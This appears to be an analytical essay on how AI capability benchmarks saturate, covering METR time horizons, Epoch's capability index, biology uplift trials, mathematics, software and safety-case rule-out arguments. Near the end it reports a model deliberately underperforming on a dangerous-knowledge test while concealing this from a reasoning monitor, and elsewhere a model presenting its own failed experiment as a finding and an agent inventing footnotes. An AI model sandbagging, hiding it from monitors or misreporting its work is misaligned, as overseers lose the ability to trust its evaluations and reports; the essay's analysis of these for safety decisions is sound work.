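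In May, METR added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It released harder tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks far longer than the original ones and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

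Comparing a horizon from the new suite directly with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be a poor way to calculate a growth rate, because the tasks have changed. The 12-hour figure may also have been too high. METR had already calculated that correcting for errors in the human times would lower it to about 7.6 hours, or to 5.3 hours with the public tasks also left out, though METR was very unsure of the correction.

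### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of timing people on tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

Estimating task lengths is cheaper than measuring them but much less accurate. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest tasks. This tends to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

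Automatic grading creates another difficulty because, as METR points out, developers can train models on any kind of task that software can grade. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, an evaluator would have to make test tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

The meaning of a time horizon also becomes less clear as horizons lengthen. People usually work with colleagues on projects that last months, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could replace someone who works entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve an extended exchange with a person.

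A horizon measured at a 99% success rate would be shorter, so it would stay within the suite's range for longer, but METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, since a suite with 2% broken tasks would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

### The dispute over a handful of tasks

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that people read far too much into the time horizons METR published in 2025. The leading models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of these tasks were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. A developer that trained its models on those subjects could lengthen their horizons considerably, even without meaning to.

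A few tasks can affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, mostly capture-the-flag tasks, which lowered the fitted curve.

The post also suggests that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give an exponential trend too. The employee attributed the trend to the data, in which task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

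METR largely agrees with its critics about the small number of tasks. A METR author says they have "really no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but defends the long-run trend.

The tasks used to measure the horizon span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the horizon at one end is wrong by a factor of two, that count changes by only one.

That defence is convincing for the long-run trend but much weaker for recent changes in it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes on the updated suite, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 were wrong by a factor of two, which its 95% interval allows, the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.6 to 6.4 months. The uncertainty is somewhat smaller than this because models tend to succeed and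 fail on the same tasks, so some of the error cancels.

A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including from failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

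Removing a few tasks can still change a single model's result a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of work.

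### Linking benchmarks through the models that took them

Epoch AI avoids the cost of timing people by using only models' scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on a method by Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This is the logistic model again, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of scores. A model gets a high capability if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high difficulty if capable models score poorly on it.

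The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If GPT-5 scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the equation predicts that a model at 174 will score about 92%.

The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty of 145.4:

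| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Capability gain that takes the score from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |
| Predicted score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Predicted score at a capability of 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI is useful for comparing this year's models because it separates models of similar ability well, as long as they are close to its difficulty. A shallow one like WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a much wider range, so it is useful for following models over several years.

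Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The index can continue past that point because some models take both an old benchmark and its replacement. Suppose that two tests each have a slope of 0.1 and that the old one has a difficulty of 130:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
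| C | not taken | 50% | 160 |

Model B scores 88% on the old test, which puts its capability at 150. It scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points higher, at 160. Model C scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 160. C is therefore 30 points ahead of A, although they have no test in common.

One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes the new test's slope. To estimate both the slope and the difficulty, Epoch AI needs at least two shared models with different capabilities, and preferably many more, because any single model might be unusually good at the new test for reasons unrelated to its general ability.

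### When the overlap runs out

A shared model links two tests well only if its scores on both are well away from 0% and 100%. If model B had scored 98% on the old test instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be 169, and at 99% it would be 176. At that level, an error of one percentage point would shift the estimates for B, the new test and every later model by seven points. Near 50%, the same error would shift them by only 0.4 points.

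GPT-5.6 Sol's results can be used to compare the difficulty of the two versions of ExploitBench, since its scores of 78.5% on the original and 11.5% on the rebuilt one are neither near the maximum nor zero. Gemini 3 Pro is less useful for comparing Google's old and new cyber tasks because it solved 11 of the 12 old tasks and none of the 13 new ones.

If every shared model scores 100% on the old test and 0% on the new one, the scores show that the new test is harder but not by how much. An evaluator could add 20 or 200 points to the new test's difficulty and to the capability of every model that can solve it, and the equation would fit almost equally well. The software would still estimate the gap between the tests, but the estimate would depend largely on choices such as how to treat scores of 0%. Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% before fitting, which on a test with a slope of 0.1 corresponds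 to a model about 69 points below the test's difficulty.

Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. The rule is sensible, but until harder benchmarks appear, it could exclude a new model that is far too capable for the existing ones.

METR faces the same problem with its oldest models. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its January suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and partly because models such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. To draw a trend from 2019, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. This assumes that each early model would have the same horizon on both suites, although GPT-4's horizon was at least a third lower on the new suite.

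Limited overlap also makes it harder to compare results between organisations. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the public data to Anthropic's benchmarks, so Anthropic's index values aren't directly comparable with the public ones, even though both come from nearly the same equation.

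### An index for cyber capability

Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber capability, the Cyber ECI. Barry uses it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores about as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Expressing the gap in months lets people understand it without knowing what a point on the index means. But the number of months also depends on how fast the closed models were improving. If they had improved twice as fast, the same gap in points would equal about half as many months.

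Rating models with a single number also assumes that all the benchmarks measure largely the same ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty, and tests a version of the index with four separate skills. For cyberattacks, Irregular's results suggest that evasion would need its own scale, since GPT-6 Astra was no better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though an overall index would rank Astra well above Sol. A defender who relies on catching intruders would need the evasion score as well as the overall one.

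## The same two failures in biology, mathematics, software and AI research

An overall index can hide differences between whole fields as well as between cyber skills. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but scored 164 on software benchmarks, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

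These gaps are small. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model with a three-point lead would score 57% when the other scored 50%. The estimates also change as Epoch AI collects more results. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, that Astra's general score had risen to 169 and Fable 5.1's to 166. To compare models in one field, evaluators need tests in that field on which the models score well above zero and well below the maximum, and such tests are much harder to build in some fields than in others.

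### Biology

Until 2025, AI developers could point to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts, but they mostly no longer can. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

If models beat experts on a test, it may still rank models, but it can no longer support a rule-out argument that depends on models doing worse than people who can do the dangerous work. On some other biology tests, models are closer to the highest achievable score. Leading models have mostly saturated BixBench, for example, which has them run code to analyse biological data.

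High scores on these tests didn't show whether a model would let beginners do anything they couldn't already do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even outperformed experts. But all the tasks were on a computer, so the study couldn't show whether the novices would succeed in a laboratory.

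Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the time, with the safety filters off. The participants got five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given only the goals, not protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

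The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The median forecaster had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, roughly 20% or more would have to succeed with them for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The results are good evidence against the increase in completions that forecasters expected, but they are compatible with any effect between cutting the completion rate to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6.

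The clearest sign of a benefit came from growing cells, a task that many people in both groups could complete. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is a little less trustworthy because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

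Hong and colleagues also looked for partial progress, because completion rates were low. They had defined a milestone for each task in advance, but most milestones came too late in the procedure to distinguish people who got halfway from people who never started. They therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models had reached that point.

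The 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than they sound because they aren't independent. Anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to last to the end. This makes them more like about four comparisons, one per task, and the same people took part in all of them. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI models helped, depending on the task.

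The models most likely helped people start and get further, without helping many more of them finish. Requests for materials fit this pattern. On the DNA design task, the group with models sent its first request sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the other group's, because the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

A wider set of checkpoints clearly helped here, but biology has no easy way to check each one. Software that compares written answers with a key can't tell whether someone contaminated a dish. Even with the right instruments, the result of a step may not be visible for days. One success criterion in the trial required cells to stay healthy through three rounds of growth, and assessors judged the results without knowing which group a participant was in. Assessors also can't tell from a failed culture which earlier step went wrong.

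The trial cost $1.9 million, by METR's figures, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The main difference is speed. Developers can run a finished benchmark on each new model within days, whereas setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check how far the faster benchmarks can be trusted.

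A trial's results depend on the users' skill as well as the model. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have used one for troubleshooting. People with more practice might do better with the same model. The models in this trial are also more than a year old, so its low completion rate is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

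### Mathematics

Mathematics has gone from near-zero scores to saturation faster than any other field. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of its research-level problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, with a score of 98%. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives the more exact figure of 97.6%, which leaves about one problem in 42 unsolved.

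Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in mathematics and many other subjects, have risen more gradually. According to Timothy Lee, the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% in April 2026. A hard test can become more useful for a while as models improve. If all the exam's questions were equally hard, each would have provided about twice as much information about the leading model in April 2026 as at launch, because p(1 − p) rose from 0.12 to 0.25.

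Early scores on both tests were low partly because evaluators limited how many tokens the models could use. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets later raised scores by about 12 points on each test.

FrontierMath's range of difficulty kept it useful for longer. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 in 2025, and the new problems still separated models after the easier ones had stopped doing so. But the benchmark's difficulty was limited because it could include only problems whose answers its authors already knew. A score of 98% could therefore come from a model slightly better than the test can measure or from one far better. According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which is a reason to suspect that it was far better.

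Epoch AI now has a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, for questions that mathematicians haven't answered. Such problems have no ceiling in the usual sense, and their solutions can't leak because none exist yet. A success can also be very convincing. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Linford, a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages, far too long for ordinary refereeing, but Alpöge also posted the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and other mathematicians confirmed within hours that it compiled.

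Failure on an open problem, by contrast, is almost no evidence of how capable a model is. No one knows how hard the problem is until someone solves it, and it may have no solution of the kind the test asks for. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty, because a famous problem attracts thousands of attempts and an obscure one perhaps a handful. Two models that both score zero on a set of open problems could be equally weak, or one could be a single idea away from solving half of them.

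Successes are also hard to turn into a success rate, because mathematicians announce the proofs they get from a model, but few publish a list of the problems it failed to solve. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so their proof shows what an expert can achieve with the model rather than what the model would score alone. Once a problem is solved, it is no longer a good test for later models, since they can learn the proof.

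The gap in difficulty between FrontierMath and the open problems resembles the one between Google's single-skill cyber tasks and its complete attacks. Evaluators could fill the mathematics gap with theorems that people proved after a model's training cutoff. They would know that a proof exists and roughly how much work it took, and Lean could check the model's proof. The theorems would need replacing for every new model, as ExploitBench's vulnerabilities do.

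### Software

SWE-bench, the best-known software benchmark, also started near zero. Released in 2023, it tests whether a model can repair faults that users reported in open-source projects, and each repair is checked with the project's own tests. The best model at launch fixed about 2% of the faults. Much of the difficulty came from the set-up, because models had to write the repair in one attempt from a selection of the code. Scores rose several times over in 2024, when researchers gave models a scaffold that let them browse and edit files. Partial progress also earned no credit, since a repair that fixed the fault but broke something else counted the same as no repair.

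In 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen the SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the leading models all scored around 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found that many of the tasks models still failed had tests that would reject a working repair. The audit also found that models could recite some of the original repairs, which had been public for years.

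The narrow range of difficulty made this worse. The programmers who screened the tasks judged that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Once models could reliably do an hour's work, only a few dozen tasks might still have distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, even if every test had been sound. METR's suite, whose software tasks take from a few seconds to more than a day, distinguished between models for longer.

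SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks, took over as the usual comparison. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The same article puts the two companies' models only two points apart on Epoch AI's general index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a two-point difference would produce a gap of about 5 percentage points, but the gap here was about 22. Either Fable 5 was particularly good at software, or its training suited this benchmark especially well. A second software test would help to decide which.

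SWE-Bench Pro may not stay useful for long either. Fable 5 already scored about as high on it as models did on SWE-bench Verified when that test stopped being useful. Whether SWE-Bench Pro can measure further progress depends mostly on how many of its remaining tasks are sound.

Terminal-Bench's developers have released new versions often enough to keep scores near the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on version 2.0 in February 2026. On version 4.0, MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, lists scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these scores come from different versions, the lower numbers don't show that the best models got worse.

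Version 4.0 convincingly separates Sol from the other two models, but not Astra from Fable 5.1. If it has about as many tasks as version 2.0, which has 89, and each model attempts each task once, the two-point gap between them has a standard error of about 7 points.

Some benchmark developers now advertise a low score as a sign of quality. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers software, biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and seven other fields, and stresses that even the best model scores only 12%. This leaves a lot of room for progress, but the average doesn't show how well a model does in any one field. If the fields count equally, a model could get 12% by scoring about 12% in all of them, or by scoring 60% in one and about 7% in each of the rest.

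### AI research

AI research includes a good deal of programming, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Such tests therefore no longer show much about what models can't do. Newsroom America reports that, according to OpenAI, its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The high scores didn't reflect that weakness because the tasks had clear goals and software could grade them.

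In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher gave models three real tasks from the staff's own work: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and transferring a finished article to two websites. An attempt passed only if the researcher would have used the result, and the models failed all three tasks.

A score of zero out of three measures almost nothing, but the researcher's notes on the failures were much more informative. The web page worked but showed wrong predictions. The article was readable after two rounds of comments but had so many small errors that starting again was quicker. On the transfer task, one agent could barely copy the text, while another copied the main text and invented the footnotes. A reader could rank these attempts from the notes. The researcher also used the notes to forecast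 when each task would become possible, and the dates with even odds ranged from late 2027 to early 2029.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October and added a finer score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a marking scheme that lists what a human employee's work would have to get right. Six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research, with about as much background information as a new employee would have. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) describes a second round with newer models a month later.

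| Model | Round | Tasks done to staff standard | Average share of the marking scheme met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 0 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 0 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 0 | 65% |

None of the six models in the November round finished any tasks, the same result as in October. But the graded scores for the same work put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, although both are at the top of Epoch AI's general index.

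The zeros are less surprising than they look because a model must meet every item on a task's marking scheme to complete it, just as it must finish every step of a 32-step attack. If each scheme has ten items and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it would complete only 14% of tasks and have about a 20% chance of completing none of 11 tasks. At 65% per item, it would complete about 1% of tasks. These figures are only a rough guide because real marking schemes differ in length and errors on the same task tend to occur together.

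The count of finished tasks also stays near zero partly because tasks are removed from the test once models can do them. Before the October results, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but keeping the chart task in the results, marked as solved, would record progress better.

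A score of 82% also doesn't mean that a model is 82% of the way to replacing an employee, because models may be meeting the easier items, as Kelly Hong and colleagues point out. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments worth running. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would probably reject the whole experiment for that one mistake, however many other items it met.

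Epoch AI's results also show why a standard between failure and full success is useful. In the November round, two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, but not the standard it expects of staff. Reporting both standards takes no extra work, and the results are easier to interpret than a percentage because each standard has a practical meaning.

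The Decoder describes a similar contrast in a test of 91 office tasks. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of them, but on 60 of the tasks at least one model scored more than half marks. Models also failed in different ways, which the share of tasks fully solved barely reflects. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable output, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources.

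METR had the same problem with judgement tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review account, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

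These two findings are hard to reconcile unless "useful" is a higher standard than the bar. If it is, the count of useful designs stayed at zero through a year of real progress, which the rougher verbal scale did capture. But that scale depends on the raters' taste, and a panel that saw better designs every few months might raise its expectations without noticing. Mixing some of last year's designs, unlabelled, into each new batch would show whether the raters had become stricter. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

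### Ordered stages and checks on each stage

Cyber evaluators can spread tasks along an attack chain because the steps of an attack follow a rough order and software can check most of the work. Other fields usually have only one of these advantages.

| Field | Does the work have ordered stages? | Can software check each stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, though models may skip some | Mostly |
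| Laboratory biology | Yes | Rarely |
| Mathematics | Only once someone has a proof | Yes, in a formal language |
| Software | Roughly | Often, given sound tests |
| AI research | Roughly, with many returns to earlier stages | Only the programming and some of the analysis |

Software is the closest match because finding a fault, proving that it is real and repairing it are separate steps with separate checks, and CyberGym-E2E already tests them together. The main risk is a bad check, as SWE-bench Verified showed. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running several different correct repairs through every test.

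Laboratory biology tasks can also be scored in stages. Scoring the trial's 22 steps revealed differences that the completion rate had hidden, and future trials could define such steps in advance and put more of them near the start. But people would still have to observe or judge many of the results, so evaluators could do this for a few models a year, not for every release.

In mathematics, Lean can check any intermediate result, but for an unsolved problem nobody can list the intermediate results beforehand. AISI had the same difficulty with Zero Energy, where it had not built in a route to the solution. For a theorem with a known proof, an evaluator could supply the first few steps and see whether the model completes the rest, as in the milestone method. But the score would measure how well the model follows that proof, and a model that found a better one might score lower.

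AI research is the hardest case because the stages that software can check are those where models are already strong. Epoch AI found that models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Partial credit based only on automatic checks would give a model high marks for correctly carrying out a pointless experiment. Evaluators therefore need people to judge experiment design and interpretation, and should report those scores separately so that high coding scores don't hide them.

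Difficulty levels are easier to transfer than stages. Epoch AI's SpireClimb has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game with built-in difficulty settings. According to Mantell and Stewart, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen found that the best models win more than 90% of games at the basic setting, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, Astra wins 17% and the other models win almost none. The basic setting is nearly saturated and most models score near zero at the hardest, so the settings in between would probably be the most useful for comparing them.

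Evaluators can adjust a task's difficulty by varying how much help it includes. A biology trial could give some participants a full protocol and others only the goal, and a research task could supply the experimental design or leave the model to choose one. This requires a reliable judgement of the final result, but not an automatic check for each stage.

Tests are likely to saturate soonest in the fields where they are easiest to build. Epoch AI found that progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived, mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so can train models on them directly. It warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

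## What a failed or exhausted test means for safety decisions

What a capability test shows about safety depends on whether the model passed or failed, and on how much easier the test is than causing the harm it stands in for.

| | Tasks much easier than the harm | Tasks about as hard as the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | Good evidence that it can't cause the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't fully exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 known flaws, so it is very unlikely to break hardened systems through unknown ones. | Weak evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every completed run. |
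| The model passes | Evaluators can't rule out the harm any more, but they haven't proved it either. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where it could see how each flaw had been fixed. | Close to proof. GPT-6 Astra took over a current browser through flaws that nobody had known about. |

When test tasks are harder than causing the harm itself, failing them is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. A model that can't break into a well-protected research network might still be able to shut down a hospital whose software is years out of date.

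A rough calculation shows how much the four results differ. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, then estimate how likely each result would be if the model had the capability and if it didn't.

| Result | Chance if the model has the capability | Chance if it doesn't | Updated probability that it has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy test | 2% | 70% | 0.7% |
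| Fails the hard test | 50% | 99% | 11% |
| Passes the easy test | 98% | 30% | 45% |
| Passes the hard test | 50% | 1% | 93% |

The inputs are invented, but they show why evaluators like easy tests that models fail. In the same example, if the easy test saturates and 95% of models without the capability pass it, a pass leaves the probability that a model has the capability at about 20%, where it started. A full score is then no warning, and evaluators have lost their only way of getting the probability below 1%.

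### The rule-out argument as a safety case

Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues put the rule-out argument for cyberattacks into this form. They call it an inability argument because its conclusion is that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards.

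The threat model specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, someone with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators begin with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This approach works only for known kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, which would be no use for a model anyone can download.

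The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks as proxies for the harm, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Ideally, evaluators set the pass mark by testing people. If an untrained person with the model's help scores as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the argument fails. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks the model is bad at.

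Evaluators then have to show that their elicitation was good enough, and the standard depends on the attacker. A government may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, while an amateur probably has only the public version and some free tools.

Because evaluators can't know every trick an attacker might use, Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds, which leave a margin between the pass mark and the harm. This margin has to be larger than the success rate on a single attempt suggests. Suppose a model solves 10% of the proxy tasks, and the attack evaluators fear is 4 units harder than those tasks on the logistic scale. The model has a 0.2% chance of completing the attack in one attempt, but a 14% chance of completing it at least once in 75 independent attempts. If the attacker also has a scaffold that adds 1.4 units of ability, about as much as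 GPT-6 Astra gained over GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's long scenarios, the chance over 75 attempts rises to 46%.

The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning each claim a probability instead. This would make many safety cases look weaker. If an argument needs five independent claims and each is 95% certain, the probability that all five are true is only about 77%.

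### Where saturation and false zeros break it

The argument depends on models failing the proxy tasks, so it can't be used once those tasks are saturated. The template's example no longer works for the leading models, which now solve most of AISI's expert-level tasks and are therefore far above apprentice level. Evaluators can rebuild the argument with harder tasks, but each replacement narrows the gap in difficulty between the proxy tasks and causing the harm. Eventually the two are about equally hard, and failing the proxy tasks shows little about whether a model could cause the harm.

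A false zero undermines a rule-out argument because the test has not elicited what the model can do, and refusals can decide the result. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 63% on 60 biology questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below its warning threshold of 80%. Counting refused and partly answered questions as successes raises the score to 90%. The scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so the decision depends on how OpenAI counts the 16 that the model refused or only partly answered. OpenAI uses the higher score, which is the right choice for a rule-out argument because it gives an upper bound. Excluding the 16 questions would give 86%, still above the threshold.

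A score of zero can also be too low for a lack of knowledge to explain. On the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired, picking one of the five candidates at random would give 20%, but Astra and a version of it trained not to refuse both scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, had scored 7.6%. Astra probably failed because of how it approached the question, for example by choosing several candidates each time, so its score is weak evidence about its knowledge of proteins.

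Deliberate underperformance has become a more serious objection since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so. A rule-out argument for a model like Astra therefore needs better evidence than a transcript with no sign of deliberate failure.

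### What developers did when their tests ran out

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had proof that the model had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that level. In response, it paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of its agentic work.

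It took until September 1 to establish that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools and web access, and asked it to break into each. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

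This is strong evidence, but OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the evidence covers only two. Irregular's tests added phones and cloud databases as targets, although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have gone slightly beyond what the tests showed. That was reasonable, since a false alarm would have meant some weeks of delay for OpenAI, while a missed danger could have done far greater harm to other people.

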